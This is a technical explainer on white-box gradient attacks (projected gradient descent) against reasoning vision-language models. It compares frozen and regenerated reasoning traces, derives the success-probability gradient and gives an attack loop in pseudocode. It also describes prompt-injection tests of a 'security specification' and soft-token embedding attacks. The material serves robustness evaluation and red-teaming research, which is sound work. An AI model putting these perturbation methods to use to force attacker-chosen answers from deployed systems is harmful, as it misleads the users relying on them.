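# White-box adversarial attacks on reasoning models: running them when the reasoning changes, and why fixed adversarial examples can mislead

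## Background on gradient attacks and models that reason before answering

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the output wrong or makes it whatever the attacker wants. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a different label. Much of the research has dealt with classifiers, which turn an image into a label in a single pass. A reasoning model instead generates text called a reasoning trace, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers. The answer depends on both the input and the trace, and an attacker who changes the input can also change the trace.

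This complicates white-box attacks in particular, where the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it. The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel, but only for one context. If that context includes text the model wrote about the previous version of the image, the direction may already be out of date.

### Perturbations, budgets and projected gradient descent

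An adversarial perturbation is the difference between the attacked input and the original. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, usually per pixel. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the natural unit for the budget is 1/255 of the full range. A budget of 16/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 16 levels in either direction. The largest budget in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is 64/255, about a quarter of the range, and a viewer may well notice a change that large.

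Perturbation budgets (ε) can be compared only when the pixels are on the same scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled an image classifier with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to one level of an 8-bit image once that network has rescaled the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level is about 0.004.

The same paper offers an explanation of why such small changes suffice. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the sum by ε·m·n. This increase can be large even when ε is small, because images contain many values. A colour image of 448×448 pixels has 602,112. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same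 way.

To find the right nudges, the attacker needs a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. For a target answer this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If a model shown a football gives the answer "cube" a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 90% it is about 0.1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) lowers this loss in many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the update that later work has mostly followed. In the form that moves towards a target, it reads:

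xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, ∇L(xₖ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed one. An attacker who wants any wrong answer, rather than a specific one, uses the loss for the correct answer and replaces the minus with a plus.

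*Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ε = 16/255 and α = 4/255, so a pixel with a value of 120 can range from 104 to 136 and moves by 4 at each step. If the gradient at this pixel is +0.02, brightening it would raise the loss. To lower the loss, PGD darkens the pixel to 116. It would take the same step if the gradient were +2, because only the sign matters. If the sign stays positive, the next three steps give 112, 108 and 104. The fifth step gives 100, which is outside the range, so the projection puts the value back at 104. If the sign then flips, the pixel moves up to 108. The result must also be a valid image. A pixel that starts at 250 could reach 266 within ε, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attackers clip values to the valid range, which here ends at 255.

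Attackers often run PGD several times, starting each run from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They based this on experiments with small-image classifiers, in which runs from many random points ended at similar loss values. The loss of such a classifier is a fixed function of the pixels. But when a model samples a reasoning trace before answering, the same image can produce a different trace, and so a different loss, on each run. The conjecture may still hold for these models, though the classifier experiments do not establish that.

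Adversarial training uses the attack as a defence. At each training update, PGD finds a perturbation within the budget that makes the model's loss high, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed input. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimising, over the weights θ, the expected value of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the correct label and the maximum is over a set of allowed perturbations δ that the defender must choose beforehand.

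### How an image becomes an answer

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder in front of it. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a vision encoder g turns the image X into feature vectors, Z = g(X). A matrix W then maps these to vectors H = W·Z, which have the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. The language model generates text from H and the vectors for the prompt. Other versions replace the matrix with a small neural network, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, but the attack works the same way.

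Arokiaraj and colleagues give the sizes for a more recent open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The encoder cuts a 448×448 image into 1,024 patches of 14×14 pixels. A projector merges each 2×2 block of patches into one, which leaves 256 visual tokens, each a vector of 3,584 numbers. These pass through the language model's 28 layers, and the model then outputs a score for each of 152,064 possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

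Each visual token is a list of real numbers that changes smoothly when a pixel changes, and it doesn't correspond to any entry in the vocabulary. Every operation from the pixels to the next-token scores is differentiable, so an attacker who has the weights can compute how each of the 602,112 pixel values affects the probability of any given next token.

The model then generates text one token at a time. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the model computes its scores, a softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and a sampler draws one token, which joins the context for the next round. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax makes the draw more or less random. The sampler usually also discards unlikely tokens. The recommended settings for reasoning with the Qwen3 models are a temperature of 0.6 and a sampler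 that keeps only the 20 most probable tokens, then narrows them to the smallest group whose probabilities sum to at least 0.95. With these settings, a perturbation that lifts a token from rank 500 to rank 30 lowers the attacker's loss, but the sampler still cannot draw that token.

A reasoning model does this in two stages, which Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, separate by what each depends on. The model generates the trace from the input and the trace so far. It generates the answer from the input and the finished trace. Writing x for the input (image and prompt), r for the trace and a for the answer:

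p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

The input x includes the pixels the attacker controls, and x appears in both factors. A perturbation can therefore affect the answer directly, by changing which answer follows from a given trace, or indirectly, by changing which trace the model generates.

### Why gradients do not pass through sampled tokens

PGD can use the direct route because, for a given trace r, the probability p(a | x, r) is a smooth function of the pixels, and backpropagation yields its gradient. The indirect route is harder to use. At every step of the trace, the token probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels, but the sampler replaces them with one discrete token.

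Suppose that at some point in its trace the model gives "round" a probability of 0.60 and "square" 0.40. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "round" if the number is below 0.60. Say it draws 0.55, so it picks "round". If the attacker changes one pixel slightly and the probability of "round" drops to 0.599, the sampler still picks "round" with the same draw. Later steps receive the same token, and the derivative of that token with respect to the pixel is zero. If further changes push the probability below 0.55, the token jumps to "square", and everything the model writes afterwards may change. The derivative does not exist at the jump. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness but still leaves flat stretches and jumps.

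The problem of passing gradients through discrete samples is older than reasoning models. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed replacing the discrete sample with a continuous one that can come arbitrarily close to it. *DTO* (2026), a paper on training models to rewrite stories, similarly passes on "softened" embeddings instead of the predicted tokens. Gradients can flow through these blends, but a blend of "round" and "square" is not text that the model would ever write. The resulting gradient is therefore an approximation, and an attack that works on the blend may not work on real text. An exact gradient would also have to account for how the perturbation changes the probability of each possible trace.

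### Terms for the text and for the attack

A simple way around the problem is to use a frozen trace, which the model generates once and the attacker keeps unchanged while optimising the pixels. The alternative is a regenerated trace, which the attacker samples again from the model under the current perturbed input. Freezing gives PGD a clean gradient, but for text that the model is unlikely to produce again. Even if every token of a 1,000-token trace had a 99% chance of recurring, the chance of getting the same trace again would be about 1 in 23,000. The attack may still work, since many differently worded traces can lead to the same answer, but the attacker cannot assume that they do.

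Evaluations also differ in how they score an attack. In a forced evaluation, the evaluator supplies the text that comes before the target answer and measures how probable the answer is after it. In a free-running evaluation, the model generates its own trace from the attacked input, and the evaluator scores whatever answer follows. Arokiaraj and colleagues use the same contrast for a model without a reasoning trace, with the three-token caption "A coconut." as the target. Their forced loss measures the probability of "coconut" when "A" is already supplied, while in free generation the model must first generate "A" itself. Researchers can also optimise an attack on fixed traces and then score it with a free-running evaluation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this for one of the attacks in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, optimising on traces sampled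 in advance and then testing on newly sampled responses to new problems.

Prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's response and that the model then continues. It is a common way to control the reasoning budget, the maximum or minimum number of tokens in the model's reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues describe a method called budget forcing, in which the evaluator inserts an end-of-reasoning marker and "Final Answer:" when the trace reaches the limit. If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the evaluator inserts "Wait," and lets it continue. McDonald and colleagues likewise supplied the opening of a final answer, then allowed at most five more tokens to leave no room for further reasoning.

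Attacks also differ in what the attacker optimised them against. A static attack is a fixed set of adversarial inputs that nobody has optimised against the model and settings under test. A transfer attack takes an adversarial input made on one model or setting and uses it on another. An attack is often both. For example, Attack-Bard is a set of 200 images perturbed on stand-in models to mislead Google's Bard, and it is both a static and a transfer attack when an evaluator runs it on OpenAI's o1. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the model, defence and settings under test. These settings include the reasoning budget, so a perturbation optimised against a model with a budget of 100 reasoning tokens becomes a transfer attack when the same model gets 16,000.

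The usual measure for all of these is the attack success rate. This is the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted or, in tests that count every error, any wrong answer.

### The claim in dispute

In January 2025 Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI claimed that reasoning models become more robust to many kinds of attack when they reason for longer. OpenAI's announcement, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), called the evidence preliminary and listed exceptions. The claim attracted attention because a longer trace requires neither adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute, nor advance knowledge of the likely perturbations. The proposed mechanism is that more reasoning gives the model more opportunity to apply a security specification, McDonald and colleagues' name for an instruction to disregard the part of the input that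 the attacker controls. In the OpenAI arithmetic tasks, for example, the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, and the attacker wrote the text between them to try to elicit an answer such as 42.

Later work disputes when this holds. Wu and colleagues accept that longer reasoning can help while the trace stays hidden, but argue that it does harm once an attacker can read or exploit the trace. McDonald and colleagues argue that extra reasoning achieves little against strong gradient-based attacks unless training has already made the model robust enough to follow instructions on attacked inputs.

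White-box attacks should be a good way to test these positions, but a larger reasoning budget affects the attack as well as the model. It puts more sampled tokens between the pixels and the answer, and the gradient can't pass through the sampling steps. If the success rate falls as the budget grows, reasoning may have helped the model resist the perturbation, or PGD may have become worse at finding perturbations that work.

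## Define a successful attack on a model that reasons first

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the perturbation stays within the budget and the classifier outputs the wrong label. For a reasoning model, there is more than one plausible definition of success, and the same perturbed image can have a success rate of 60% under one and 29% under another. The evaluator therefore has to choose a definition before running the attack.

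### Choices to fix in advance

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), white-box access covers what the attacker can read, sometimes including the training pipeline. The evaluator still has to decide what the attacker can change.

Pixels are the realistic choice, since anyone who uploads an image or posts one online controls them. Some attacks change embedding vectors instead. In the gradient attack by Zaremba and colleagues, the attacker inserts "soft tokens", arbitrary vectors placed where the model expects word vectors. They call this attack model unrealistic, because a standard API doesn't accept such vectors, but suggest that it may give an upper bound on the attacker's success. Embedding attacks need a budget, as pixel attacks do. Without one, the soft tokens grew to more than 1,000 times the norm of ordinary embeddings, and a modest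 number of them pushed the success rate to nearly 100%. When Zaremba and colleagues capped the norm, the attack was harder to optimise, and they were less confident that it was as strong as possible.

The next choice is whether the attacker can write a prefill. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can, but someone who only supplies an image usually can't. Access also varies among hosted services. In a September 2025 copy of its documentation, Anthropic allowed prefill only with extended thinking switched off. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for the agent-building software Agno, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill at all. If the attacker can't write a prefill, the final test should not include one written to help the attacker. Any prefill that the evaluator uses to control the reasoning budget is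 part of the setting under test and can change the result by itself.

A white-box attacker can read every trace while preparing the attack, but may not be able to read or reuse traces from the deployed model. Anthropic's API, for example, returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks. For some accounts and models, it also rejects a request if the user has changed the messages that came before an earlier reasoning block. While it optimises, a frozen-trace attack keeps the reasoning about a clean image, swaps in a perturbed image and has the model continue from the old reasoning. A user could not make that swap through the API where this rule applies.

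The attacker's goal may be any error or one target answer, and some targets are harder for the model to produce than others. Zaremba and colleagues tested arithmetic goals that included the answer 42, which requires no calculation, and "the correct answer times 7", which requires the model to solve the problem first. When they filled the prompt with examples of the times-7 pattern, the attack's success rate first rose with more reasoning and only later fell towards zero. They think that the model initially had too little compute to follow the attacker's pattern. A low success rate at a small reasoning budget can therefore mean that the target was too hard for the model, rather than that the model is robust.

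If any error counts as a success, the evaluator needs to report the error rate under attack alongside the rates on clean inputs and under random perturbations. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a sample of visual-search questions. It answered 42% correctly on clean images, 29% after random perturbations and about 9% after PGD with ε = 4/255. Counting every error as a success would give the attack a success rate of about 91%, but the model already got 58% wrong on clean images and 71% wrong under random perturbations.

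The last choice is how the model picks its tokens. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, one image gives one answer and the attack either works or fails. McDonald and colleagues counted their shape-naming attack as successful if the model's greedy output was "Cube" within 100 PGD steps. With sampled decoding, the same image has a success rate between 0 and 1. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that scoring a single greedy response overestimates robustness and that the ranking of models can change once the evaluator samples. Adding sampling to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

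Part of that increase comes from the definition, since Beyer and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of its sampled responses succeeds. An attack that works in 5% of runs has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of working at least once in 50 runs. The right figure to use depends on how many attempts a real attacker would get, but the two are not comparable.

Evaluators should generally use the deployed model's sampling settings. For image tasks with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, Qwen lists a temperature of 1.0, a maximum output of 40,960 tokens and no greedy decoding. NVIDIA's page for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B lists a temperature of 0.6. Evaluators must also decide how to count runs that reach the token limit without an answer. These runs are failures for an attacker who wants the model to answer "cube", but an attacker who wants any error might reasonably count them as successes.

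### Why the model should write its own trace

The reported success rate should come from a free-running evaluation, in which the model generates its own reasoning, because a deployed model isn't given the trace that the attacker used during optimisation. A high score in a forced evaluation, which supplies that trace, is little evidence that the attack works if the attacked model would now reason differently on its own.

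There is some evidence that models treat supplied text differently from their own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the traces of reasoning models facing a decision. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had effects near zero on the final decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects. A frozen trace resembles the third kind of inserted sentence, because the model wrote it about a different image. The comparison is loose, since these experiments changed sentences and left the input alone, but it suggests that a model's response to a frozen trace does not reliably predict its response after a trace it generates for the current image.

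Another of their experiments shows that a change to the input can affect the answer through the text of the trace. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 questions on which the hint was effective. For each, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. A perturbed image could plausibly also affect the answer by changing what the model writes in its trace.

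Chen and colleagues show when an attack can succeed while ignoring the reasoning. They mainly studied latent reasoning models, which carry intermediate results in a few continuous vectors instead of written text. Their PGD attack raised the probability of one chosen wrong token at the question's final punctuation mark, before any reasoning began, and stopped once the model gave any wrong answer. The loss therefore targeted one token before the reasoning, while the test of success accepted any wrong answer after it. The attack still cut the accuracy of one model, LVR, from 72% to 0.33% on the visual-search questions. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the latent vectors of the image models with zeros, accuracy barely changed. The reasoning contributed little to the answer, so a loss computed before it was a good enough substitute. An attacker can't rely on such a loss when the answer depends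 on a long written trace.

Free runs take more compute, since each may generate thousands of tokens, and PGD can't differentiate a yes-or-no outcome. It therefore makes sense to use a forced loss inside the optimiser and free runs for the reported result. The reported runs should also be new ones, sampled after the optimisation ends. Suppose a model errs in 10% of runs whatever the attacker does, and the evaluator samples one answer after each of 20 PGD steps, stopping at the first error. The attack will appear to succeed about 88% of the time, even though the perturbation has no effect. Sampling the final image again would bring the measured rate back to about 10%.

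### The objective and its gradient

Let x be the original input, δ the perturbation, z the trace (written r in the earlier formula) and y* the target answer. The probability that a free run ends in the target is

P(δ) = Σ_z p(z | x+δ) · p(y* | z, x+δ)

The sum covers every trace the model could write, and each term is the probability that the model writes that trace multiplied by the probability that the target follows it. For an attacker who wants any error, the objective is 1 minus the same sum with the correct answer in place of y*. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general form, in which the attacker maximises the average reward over the model's possible responses. If the reward is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, this average equals P(δ).

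Both factors depend on δ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇P(δ) = Σ_z p(z | x+δ) · ∇p(y* | z, x+δ) + Σ_z p(y* | z, x+δ) · ∇p(z | x+δ)

The first is already an average over traces, because p(z | x+δ) weights each of its terms. To turn the second into an average as well, replace ∇p with p · ∇log p, which is the same quantity. Writing E_z for the average over traces that the model generates from the perturbed input,

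∇P(δ) = E_z[ ∇p(y* | z, x+δ) ] + E_z[ p(y* | z, x+δ) · ∇log p(z | x+δ) ]

The first term covers the direct route from the pixels to the answer, and the second covers the indirect route through the reasoning trace. The second term makes a trace more likely in proportion to how often it leads to the target. It does not require a gradient through the sampler, because once the model has written a trace, log p(z | x+δ) is a sum of log token probabilities that backpropagation can differentiate with respect to the pixels. The second term is difficult to estimate for long traces because the average over sampled traces is noisy.

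The same mathematics appears in work on training. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to maximise the average probability of a reference answer after the model's own reasoning traces. They call the two parts of the gradient the "reasoning term" and the "reference answer term". An attacker aims for the wrong answer instead of the right one, and differentiates with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

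A frozen-trace attack whose loss covers only the answer estimates only the first term, and it uses a single trace that the attacked model may never generate. For their soft tokens, Zaremba and colleagues used a somewhat broader loss, the log probability of a fixed trace followed by the target answer. This loss also rewards the attacker for keeping the trace likely, but it covers only one of the many traces in the sum.

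P(δ) can differ from the success rate an evaluator wants to report for two reasons. First, the same answer can be worded in several ways. Zhou and colleagues point out that their objective equals the usual right-or-wrong reward only if exactly one string counts as correct, whereas a grader may accept both 8/5 and 1.6. Likewise, if an attacker's loss targets "cube", it doesn't count "a cube", though the evaluator probably would. Second, the same characters can split into different tokens depending on their neighbours, so pasting an answer after a trace can produce a token sequence that the model would not generate. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by ending the trace one character before the close of the answer tag, where the tokens always split the same way.

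The probability of a target with several tokens is the product of its token probabilities. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), another paper on training, also considers their arithmetic and geometric means as rewards. The arithmetic mean can be misleading. For a two-token target with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, it is 0.455, but the model writes the full target less than 1% of the time. Using only the opening of a response as the target is also risky. In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, an attack gave the intended opening a probability above 60%, but the model then continued in a way that defeated the attack. They call a loss based on such a target inconsistent, because improving the loss does not necessarily improve the attack.

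### An example with three traces

Suppose the image shows a football and the target answer is "cube". On the clean image, the model writes one of two traces. It writes trace A 90% of the time, describing a round outline, and then answers "cube" with probability 0.05. The other 10% of the time, it writes trace B, which focuses on the flat panels and their straight edges, and then answers "cube" with probability 0.80. These numbers are invented.

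An attacker who samples one trace to freeze will most likely get A. PGD then finds a perturbation that raises the probability of "cube" after A from 0.05 to 0.60, so a forced evaluation on A gives 60%. But the perturbation also changes what the model writes in free runs. It now writes A only 30% of the time and B still 10%. In the remaining 60%, it writes a new trace, C, which mentions the odd texture and ends by identifying the object as a ball. After C, the probability of "cube" is 0.05.

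A different attacker makes the model write trace B 90% of the time without changing the probability of each answer after a given trace. Each cell in the table gives the probability of the trace multiplied by the probability that "cube" follows it.

| Image | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Free-running success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.10 × 0.80 | – | 0.125 |
| Attack on frozen trace A | 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.10 × 0.80 | 0.60 × 0.05 | 0.29 |
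| Attack that makes B likely | 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.90 × 0.80 | – | 0.725 |

The frozen-trace attack succeeds at a rate of 0.29, which is more than double the clean rate but less than half the rate measured in the forced evaluation. If the model had kept writing traces A and B as often as before, the same perturbation would have reached 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.62. The shift towards trace C accounts for the whole difference.

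Forced evaluation on trace A also ranks the two attacks in the wrong order. The attack that raises the probability of B leaves the probability of "cube" after A unchanged at 0.05, so moving in that direction would not improve the loss for PGD on frozen A. Yet this attack succeeds in 72.5% of free runs. An evaluator who tried only the frozen-trace attack would report a 29% success rate and make the model look considerably more robust than it is.

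### Why average log loss can rank attacks wrongly

One improvement is to sample several traces and minimise the target's log loss averaged over them, but this average is a different objective from the success rate.

An attack might give the target a probability of 0.8 after one reasoning trace and 0.001 after another, equally likely trace. Its success rate is the average of the two, about 40%. The log losses are 0.22 and 6.91, which average 3.57, whereas averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives −ln(0.4005), or 0.92. A second attack that gives the target a probability of 0.1 after both traces succeeds only 10% of the time, but its average log loss is lower, at 2.30. An attacker who minimises average log loss would therefore choose the second attack.

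This happens because the logarithm heavily penalises very small probabilities. In the gradient of the average log loss, each trace's contribution to the first term is divided by its target probability, so the trace at 0.001 gets 800 times the weight of the trace at 0.8. PGD therefore works mostly on the trace where the target is least likely. Zhou and colleagues make a similar criticism of two earlier training methods. If a trace concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, those methods still push the model to answer 6 after it. The equivalent in an attack is trying to make the model answer "cube" after a trace that concludes "ball", when it might be easier to make a more promising trace more likely.

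For a targeted attack, the success rate is at least e^(−average log loss), so an average loss of 0.1 guarantees a success rate of at least 90%. A high average loss rules out very little. In the example, the average loss is 3.57, which gives a lower bound of under 3%, but the true success rate is 40%.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has no such guarantee. This attacker tries to raise the average loss of the correct answer, and a single trace can raise that average a lot. If the correct answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.000001 after two equally likely traces, the average loss is about 7, but the model answers wrongly only 55% of the time. If the probability is 0.05 after both traces, the average loss is lower, about 3, and the model answers wrongly 95% of the time.

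Researchers met this problem earlier with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an image many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. The PGD attack in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) averaged the log losses over noisy copies, which the paper acknowledges "is not actually the attack objective of interest". In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) instead averaged the probabilities before taking the logarithm. They call the distinction "subtle, but very important" and report that this version gave their strongest attacks. Taking the logarithm of the average doesn't change the sign of any pixel's gradient, so PGD takes the same step with or without it.

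Attackers of reasoning models can make the same correction by averaging the target's probability over traces before taking the logarithm, but this solves less of the problem than it did for smoothing. In smoothing, the noise came from a fixed distribution that the attacker could not influence, so the gradient had no counterpart to the second term. A reasoning model's traces depend on the perturbed image, so an attack that averages over traces frozen at the start still misses any change in what the model writes. A small sample may also leave out the most useful trace. In the football example, four traces drawn from the clean image have a 66% chance of not including B.

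## Run projected gradient descent when the reasoning is regenerated

An attacker can sample a new reasoning trace as the image changes, so that each gradient is based on text the model would write for the current image. But successive gradients then come from different traces, which makes them noisy, and generating the traces takes a lot of compute.

No published experiment seems to have compared frozen and regenerated traces in attacks on the same reasoning model. McDonald and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran PGD only on models that answer without reasoning first. They tested one reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, but their 30 runs used the fixed Attack-Bard images. The recommendations below on refreshing, averaging and step size are therefore untested on reasoning models. They follow from the objective P(δ) and from how noisy gradients behave in general.

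The closest thing to a direct white-box test comes from robotics. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) ran ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255 against DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a text plan and then outputs robot actions, and scored whole simulated episodes. DeepThinkVLA completed 93.0% of its tasks without the attack and 49.8% under it, while OpenVLA-OFT, which has no reasoning stage, fell from 96.5% to 18.2%.

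This may be evidence that the written plan helps, or the attack on DeepThinkVLA may simply have been weaker. A single gradient step cut DeepThinkVLA's success to 55.8%, and ten-step PGD lowered it by only 6 more points. Against OpenVLA-OFT, one step left success at 83.5% and ten steps cut it to 18.2%. Extra steps help less when gradients are noisy or out of date, which may be why they added so little against DeepThinkVLA. Another reason to doubt that the plan helps is that switching it off made no detectable difference to DeepThinkVLA's success under random image noise.

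### The attack loop

The loop below is ordinary PGD, but it also samples reasoning traces from the current image and periodically lets the model answer freely.

```
δ ← random start within ±ε
for step = 1 to N:
    on the first step, and every k steps after it:
        sample M traces from the model, given x + δ
    for each trace z:
        p(z) ← probability of the target answer, given x + δ and z
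    loss ← −log(average of p(z) over the M traces)
    g ← gradient of the loss with respect to δ, traces fixed
    δ ← δ − α · sign(g)
    clip δ to ±ε, and x + δ to the valid pixel range
    every c steps:
        let the model reason and answer freely R times on x + δ
        save δ and its number of successes
rerun the most successful saved images and keep the best
score that image on new random seeds
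```

The safe way to compute the gradient is to run the image, prompt, trace and target through the model again with gradients switched on. Software that generates text normally stores the vectors computed for earlier tokens and reuses them, without recording what backpropagation needs. Those vectors depend on the pixels even though the trace tokens are now fixed, because each layer of the model passes information from the image tokens to the trace tokens. If an attacker reuses the stored vectors as constants, the gradient leaves out part of the pixels' direct effect on the answer.

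Image preprocessing can also stop gradients from reaching the pixels, as Chen and colleagues found with the standard image processor for Qwen2.5-VL. They wrote differentiable equivalents of the steps for resizing, normalising and merging patches, used these to optimise the perturbation, and then tested it with the original processor. This test matters because a perturbation might exploit small differences between the two versions.

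Some traces will reach the token limit before the model finishes reasoning, which leaves no natural place for the target answer. If the attacker discards these traces, the gradient covers only cases where the model reasons briefly. If the attacker ends them with an end-of-reasoning marker, the loss applies to a model with a forced reasoning budget. Either can be reasonable, but the choice should match the setting in which the attack is evaluated.

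### How often to refresh the trace

The refresh interval k and the number of traces M determine how well the gradient reflects the model's current behaviour. The table compares four choices of k and M for an attack on 200 images, with 100 steps per image and 2,048 tokens per trace. Refreshing one trace at every step requires generating 200 × 100 × 2,048 tokens, or about 41 million.

| Traces used for the gradient | Bias on the direct route | Noise | Tokens generated |
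|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen trace from the clean image | Grows as the perturbation changes what the model writes | None from step to step, but the result depends on which trace the attacker drew | 0.4 million |
| One trace, refreshed every 10 steps | Builds up for 10 steps, then resets | High, and the same error affects 10 steps in a row | 4.1 million |
| One trace, refreshed every step | None | High, but independent at each step | 41 million |
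| Four traces, refreshed every step | None | Half as high as with one trace | 164 million |

The bias column covers only the direct route. With a loss on the answer alone, all four choices miss the indirect one.

How much a frozen trace matters depends on how far the attack changes the text and how much the answer relies on that text. In the robot experiments, a one-step attack changed the wording of DeepThinkVLA's plans considerably (an edit distance of 0.37 to 0.43 from the clean plan) but changed their meaning less (a semantic similarity of 0.90 to 0.92). Trinh and colleagues found that larger changes in the plan correlated with larger changes in the robot's actions (0.44 over 3,000 cases), though this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

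In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues attacked models that reason in text, then swapped the reasoning traces. Each model answered the attacked question after the trace it had written for the clean one, and the clean question after the trace it had written for the attacked one. The attack added an adversarial text prefix to mathematical word problems for Qwen3-0.6B, and perturbed the images in three sets of questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

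| Model and questions | Clean question, clean trace | Clean question, attacked trace | Attacked question, clean trace | Attacked question, attacked trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 70.67 | 35.33 | 70.33 | 32.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, V* | 42.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 8.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMVP | 72.67 | 31.33 | 40.00 | 9.33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 56.00 | 24.00 | 52.00 | 18.00 |

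For Qwen3-0.6B, nearly all the damage came through the trace. The model answered only 32.33% of the attacked questions correctly after its own traces, compared with 70.33% after the clean traces. An evaluator who used only the clean traces would have concluded that the attack did nothing. In the image experiments, the perturbation did harm both through the trace and directly on V* and MMVP, while on MMStar the clean trace restored most of the lost accuracy.

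These attacks did not use PGD on a frozen trace, which would have optimized only the direct route and might have had a larger effect through it. Still, the swaps show that most of an attack's effect can come through the indirect route, and a loss computed after the clean trace would capture almost none of that indirect effect.

An attacker can also check how out of date a trace is without generating a new one. The gradient pass gives the probability of every trace token under the current image, and the sum of their natural logarithms is the log-probability of the whole trace. If that sum has fallen by 2.3 since the model wrote the trace, the trace is now ten times less likely. The attacker could refresh the trace when the average fall passes some threshold, instead of at fixed intervals. A large fall may overstate the problem, since the model may now be writing the same argument in different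 words.

### Choosing the trace in advance

There is a way to use a fixed trace without letting it go out of date, which is to make the model write it. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, attack robot models with a printed patch placed in the scene. They choose a target trace r* and a target action a*, and use PGD to minimise a loss that includes

−log p(r* | x+δ) − λ · log p(a* | r*, x+δ)

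for models that output actions as tokens. The first part makes the model more likely to write the chosen trace, and the second makes the chosen action more likely after it. The full loss also has terms that make the patch less conspicuous.

With λ = 1, lowering this part of the loss raises a lower bound on the probability of the target. The model can reach the target through many traces, and r* is one of them, so the total probability of the target is at least p(r*) · p(a* | r*). This bound is useful for short traces. If the model gives each token of a 50-token trace a probability of 99%, it writes the full trace about 61% of the time. For a trace of thousands of tokens, the bound is nearly useless, and only free-running tests can show whether the attack works.

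Apart from those tests, the method doesn't require generating text during optimisation. But the attacker has to know in advance which trace would lead to the target and be easy to induce. Sampling traces using the current image avoids having to guess this.

### What expectation over transformation covers

Averaging gradients over several sampled traces resembles expectation over transformation, which Huang and colleagues credit to Athalye and colleagues (2018). In that method, the attacker optimises one perturbation over a distribution of transformations so that it works on average across them. Huang and colleagues use the method to make their patch work in the physical world.

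The method also applies to defences with a random component. Suppose a defence crops each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed through one crop may be useless for the next, so the attacker samples perhaps 20 crops, computes the gradient through each, and steps along the average. For a reasoning model, the attacker samples reasoning traces instead of crops.

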